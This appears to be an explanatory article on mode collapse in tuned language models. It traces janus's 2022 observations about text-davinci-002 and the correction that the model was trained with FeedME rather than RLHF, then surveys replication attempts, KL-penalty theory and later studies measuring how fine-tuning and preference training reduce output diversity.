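The original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On 19 November 2022, eleven days after publication, janus announced in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus removed "due to RLHF" from the title and added a correction at the top, but left the body unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever janus had attributed the model's behaviour to RLHF.

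The method, which OpenAI called FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. RLHF was a natural suspect, because it gives no credit for variety. OpenAI's public statements also made the mistake easy. It called the models on sale InstructGPT, the name of the models in its RLHF paper, and mentioned only in a side note that it had trained them with a "similar but slightly different" method. In a LessWrong thread from February 2025, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant accused the company of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022. Another replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied but had done little as an organisation to clear up the confusion.

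The observations still stand after the correction, but their cause is different. Avoiding RLHF may not be enough to preserve a model's range, because training it to imitate highly rated outputs can narrow it too. Suppose that a fifth of a model's answers are evasive, and that raters give top marks to half of these but to only 5% of the others. Evasive answers then make up 71% of the top-rated set. If a model learns to imitate that set and raters score its outputs in the same way, the share in the next set is 96%. This may explain the answers about bugs, but it doesn't explain the answer 97 as easily, because raters have little reason to prefer one random number to another.

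RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. When a commenter asked which models wrote the top-rated samples, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, answered that they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. If some of those models were trained with RLHF and had attractors of their own, text-davinci-002 could have learned the attractors by imitation. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the models, so outsiders could not tell whether this had happened.

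### The replication attempt of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, researchers at Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which compares text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003. They used two of janus's prompts for random numbers and added several of their own, including imitations of a Python session and a command line. For each prompt, they measured the entropy of the next token. An even spread over the 101 integers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If one number has half the probability and the rest is spread evenly, the entropy falls to 4.32 bits.

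The collapse onto 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. Across four prompts, the researchers did not find that the base model consistently had higher entropy than the tuned ones, but they agreed that text-davinci-002 had collapsed on both of janus's prompts. Some measurements were uncertain because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only some of the tokens, and because on one prompt text-davinci-002 mostly didn't answer with a number.

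They also gave davinci the beginning of the lawyer's story. In six of ten continuations somebody soon left, and three others repeated endlessly. The early departure may therefore be partly due to the story, not only to tuning. But the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which would sharpen probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to about 81%, 15% and 4%. A base model at that setting loses much of the variety that janus valued, so the test can't show whether davinci would have ended the story the same way at temperature 1.

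The researchers also had a theoretical argument, based on RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. When this penalty is small, the output distributions of the tuned and starting models must have similar entropies. In the example with 101 integers, the collapse reduces entropy by 2.34 bits, and the unweighted penalty is exactly the same. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so if the argument is right, RLHF should preserve more variety.

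How much protection this gives depends on how heavily the developer weights the penalty, and the researchers conceded that their bound might be too loose to matter in practice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues nearly the opposite for common settings such as a weak penalty. When supervised fine-tuning comes first, as it did for text-davinci-003, the penalty also can't restore any variety that the fine-tuning removed.

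The researchers took the results for text-davinci-003 as evidence that RLHF samples had not caused the collapse in text-davinci-002. That inference is weak because text-davinci-003 came out later and can't have generated the samples OpenAI used to train text-davinci-002.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern called the attempt interesting but unconvincing. After several hours of generating Japanese waka verse, Gwern had not got a single usable poem from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and even its forms. Gwern ranked davinci as the most diverse, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003. text-davinci-002 also gave mediocre work by default, but a few examples in the prompt were enough to improve it, whereas text-davinci-003 was harder to improve this way. These are one person's impressions, though Gwern had spent a great deal of time on poetry with these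 models.

Gwern mainly argued that the entropy of the next token can miss sameness across whole texts. A chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many good moves at every turn, all leading to victory. The wedding-party model could have been similar. A story with 30 points where the model chooses evenly between two wordings has 30 bits of entropy and more than a billion possible versions, but all of them can still end at a wedding. Gwern proposed comparing complete texts through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One of the Conjecture researchers had already tried this and given up, because OpenAI's embedding model put similar continuations far apart. The same researcher said the post was not meant to call janus's results wrong.

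Other commenters noticed that the first version treated davinci as the base of both tuned models, when OpenAI had built them on code-davinci-002. The researchers corrected the base model in their main comparison, and most of their observations held. They lost one striking result, because code-davinci-002 never showed by far the lowest entropy, as davinci had on one prompt. The test with the lawyer's story still used davinci.

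janus's post had the same weakness. In a footnote, janus wrote that code-davinci-002 was probably the true base and that its random numbers were typically very similar to davinci's, which protects the result about 97 but not the other comparisons. Repeating them with the right model was about to become much harder. OpenAI announced the withdrawal of code-davinci-002 on the day the replication attempt appeared, and a commenter posted the news beneath it.

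## What later studies found about tuning and diversity

Later researchers mostly avoided these problems by using open models, whose developers publish the base model alongside the tuned versions and often describe each stage of training. They also compared whole texts instead of only the next token. Most found that tuning makes a model's writing less varied, but they disagree about how much of the lost variety was worth having.

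### What to measure

Next-token entropy, the measure used in the 2023 replication attempt, can miss similarities between whole texts, so researchers also compare several complete answers to one prompt. They can also compare answers from different models, or answers to different prompts, which reveals habits that persist whatever the user asks. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the variety of next tokens from the variety of whole outputs, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affect them in different ways.

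Most studies of whole texts measure diversity with embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common, so one minus the average similarity between pairs of texts measures how much their meanings vary. Other methods count distinct words and phrases, or use a classifier to check whether answers contradict each other.

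### Why rewards narrow a model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out what RLHF would produce if training reached its goal exactly. Without a penalty, the model would collapse onto the top-scoring text even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With a penalty of strength β for leaving the starting model, the best solution is

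new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that three answers have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 bits |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 1.27 bits |
| Tuned, β = 0.1 | 92% | 8% | almost 0% | 0.38 bits |

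The weaker penalty makes answer B much less likely, even though B is nearly as good as A. The formula multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.2/β), which is 1.2 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.1.

Tuning doesn't change the relative probabilities of two answers that earn the same reward, so in theory a model could keep every equally good opening for a story. In practice the rewards are seldom equal, because raters have preferences. If 60% of raters prefer one of two words, a standard reward model scores that word higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. After tuning with β at 0.1, a base model that had used both words equally would choose the majority's word 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the general result that RLHF greatly over-represents the majority's preference when people disagree.

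Raters may also share a taste for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that people prefer text that is easy to process and sounds like what they have read before. They wrote the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability) + noise,

where α measures how strongly raters prefer typical text. Putting this into the formula above gives

new probability ∝ base probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β).

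Among equally good answers, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β). When α equals β, the temperature halves, and base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

To test the idea, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a collection of responses rated by people. Raters still tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer with the higher probability under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's.

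That is good evidence of a preference, but it doesn't quite separate familiarity from other qualities. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable. The test also used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so we can't tell from the estimates how much narrowing to expect. A preference for familiar text can only exaggerate what the base model already favours, so it can't explain why text-davinci-002 favoured 97 when davinci had favoured 42.

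### Early measurements

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability turn out to be right 80% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model came close to this on multiple-choice exam questions and that the tuned model was clearly worse. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same loss as a general risk of RLHF. The GPT-4 result compares a tuned model with its own base, but it concerns the probabilities of single answers, so it is little evidence about the diversity of stories or ideas.

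Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the diversity of whole texts. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than those of the model with only supervised fine-tuning. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. A measure that used a classifier to detect contradictions between summaries showed no meaningful difference in either case.

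RLHF produced better summaries, including of news articles, which were unlike its training data. But the diversity comparison is between two tuned models, so it can't show how much variety supervised tuning had already removed from the base model. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in diversity between models tuned to follow general instructions, though they suspected that their measures worked poorly on longer answers.

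Two further results complicate the theory. When the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, the chosen summaries were about as varied across posts as unselected ones, or more so. This automates what a Loom user does, and it suggests that choosing outputs by a reward narrows them less than training the model on that reward. When the researchers tried a stronger penalty, which should have preserved variety, both the quality of the summaries and their variety for a given post fell. Korbak's formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly, and real training may stop somewhere else.

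### Tuned models against their own base

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and most were at least ten times further from an even spread than the base model by a standard statistical measure. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, as the theory of familiar text would predict.

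When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the tuned ones spread their choices much more evenly, but they did it by avoiding repeats. Every tuned model most often produced no repeats, while the base model most often produced three, as did a true random process.

The tuned models did worse in games because they were more predictable. In one game, the model picked a hiding place, and an opponent that knew the model's probabilities always searched the most likely spot. Hiding perfectly at random would succeed about 86% of the time. The larger base model succeeded 76% of the time, the version with only supervised fine-tuning 53%, and the other three between 31% and 35%.

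A small poetry test is the most relevant to Cyborgism. For each of four topics, people compared five poems from the larger base model with five from each of two tuned versions. On all four topics, they judged a base-model poem the most original, but they never judged one the most pleasant. In overall preference, a base-model poem came first on one topic, although the base model's poems had the lowest median rank. This is roughly what someone choosing the best of a batch would see from a high-variance writer, but the test included only 20 base-model poems.

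*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where variety disappears. It studies Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. Two of the family's lines, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. A third line, RL-Zero, applies only the reinforcement learning, directly to the base model. The table shows how much variety of meaning changes at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over 15 tasks.

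| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity the most in both full lines. janus's earlier correction fits this result, since text-davinci-002 showed mode collapse without RLHF. The choice of training examples seems to matter. Think learned from the outputs of just two teacher models, while Instruct started from Think's supervised checkpoint, trained on a broader mix and regained some of the lost diversity.

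These results don't rule out RLHF as a cause of lost variety, because the reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 used automatic checks instead of a model of human preferences. DPO does learn from preferences, and Instruct lost 23 points at that stage. RL-Zero also kept its variety partly because training changed it less. It solved 50–61% of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base and 93% for Think.

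In story writing, the tuned models' vocabulary became more varied, but their stories became more alike in meaning. Among 16 stories from one prompt, the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, so the gap could well be larger at the settings a Loom user would choose.

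*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" written by base models of several sizes and by their official tuned versions. The tuned models were much less varied than their bases, and in most tests the larger tuned models were less varied than the smaller ones. All of these comparisons use open models. Outsiders can't run them on the leading closed assistants because the companies don't release the base models.

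### How much of the variety was error

Varied answers aren't useful if they are wrong, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again using only correct answers. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the lost variety remained, so nearly all of it had been error. The share was 38% on another set, 57–64% on maths problems, and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements. These results partly support both sides of the argument, since the lost variety was mostly error on some tasks and mostly useful on others.

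The maths results also show that variety helped the base model but did not bring it up to Think's accuracy. Taking the most common of 16 answers to the school problems raised the base model's accuracy by about 24 points, to roughly 80%. Think started at 93% and gained only 0.4 points, because its answers were nearly all alike.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against the base model in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They counted an output only if it was acceptable and different from the others. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs were considered different if their results differed.

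Shypula and colleagues found that, by this measure, every kind of tuning they tested increased diversity over the model's own base. This is compatible with the other studies, because a tuned model can repeat itself more and still produce more distinct working programs. Suppose that eight of a base model's 32 programs run and all eight do different things, while 28 of a tuned model's 32 programs run but do only 14 different things. Shypula and colleagues saw signs of this tradeoff when they looked at working programs alone, where models trained on preferences had more duplicates than models with only supervised fine-tuning. They did not report that comparison for base models.

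They found a similar advantage for tuned models on 100 creative writing prompts, and larger models did better than smaller ones. In this test, though, an AI judge scored both quality and similarity. Karouzos's study also used an AI judge, which preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that such judges match human ratings less well when people disagree about which answers are good, which is a serious weakness in a judge of fiction.

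Counting acceptable outputs also credits a competent paragraph nearly as much as a brilliant one, so it is a poor guide for someone working as janus did. Shypula and colleagues included either no examples or two simple ones in their prompts, whereas janus built up long contexts to guide a base model. The Shypula study is a fair test of a base model given a short request, which is how most people would use one.

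### When different models agree

A user who wants more varied answers may not gain much by switching assistants. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers to each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

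These figures don't come from comparing tuned models with their own base models, so they can't show that tuning causes the similarity. Models may also agree because they were trained on much the same text.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, also questioned how impressive the numbers are. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. Schaeffer's team instead looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with clearly different ideas, and 20–32% of these still had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study the share for all pairs was 61%, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the new baseline, so a real effect remains, but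 it is much smaller than the first comparison implied.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The models' answers seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI label the original answers, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. That shows little diversity, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers nobody can tell whether the models have narrowed to a few ideas or are accurately reflecting what people write. The team tried to collect human answers online but gave up on using them as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

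### Getting variety back

If tuning only hides the base model's range, a better prompt might bring it back. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a prompt that asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. The reasoning is that a model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical joke, but the most typical answer to a request for a distribution is itself a varied set. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as an ordinary request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

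The benefit of Verbalized Sampling may not come from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request to list all the answers and found it no better overall. On one set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o scored 93% for coverage with the plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, much as the tuned models did with random numbers, and that may be all a writer choosing between drafts needs.

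Rewording a single request has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers' embeddings more spread out, and the strongest cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a rise that could have been due to chance. In the "Once upon a time" experiment, neither brainstorming first nor asking for several different stories at once closed the gap with the base models.

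Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem on their own. Their test was narrow, since they only stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering. This lowered accuracy and left variety almost unchanged.

Developers can also change the training to preserve more diversity. The usual penalty for diverging from the base model averages over the tuned model's own outputs, so it stays small even when the tuned model drops some answers. If a model has five equally common styles and abandons four, the penalty is only 2.3 bits before weighting. An alternative called forward KL averages over the base model's outputs, so the penalty grows without limit as any one style disappears. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), researchers built a model that solved database problems in five styles and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Under the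 usual penalty, most of its answers fell into a single style, while forward KL preserved considerably more of the range. The training method in *Diverse Preference Learning* also produced more varied output than standard preference training.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a method in which a base model and a tuned one generate a text together, to combine the range of the first with the reliability of the second. The method requires no retraining, but it does require access to a base model.
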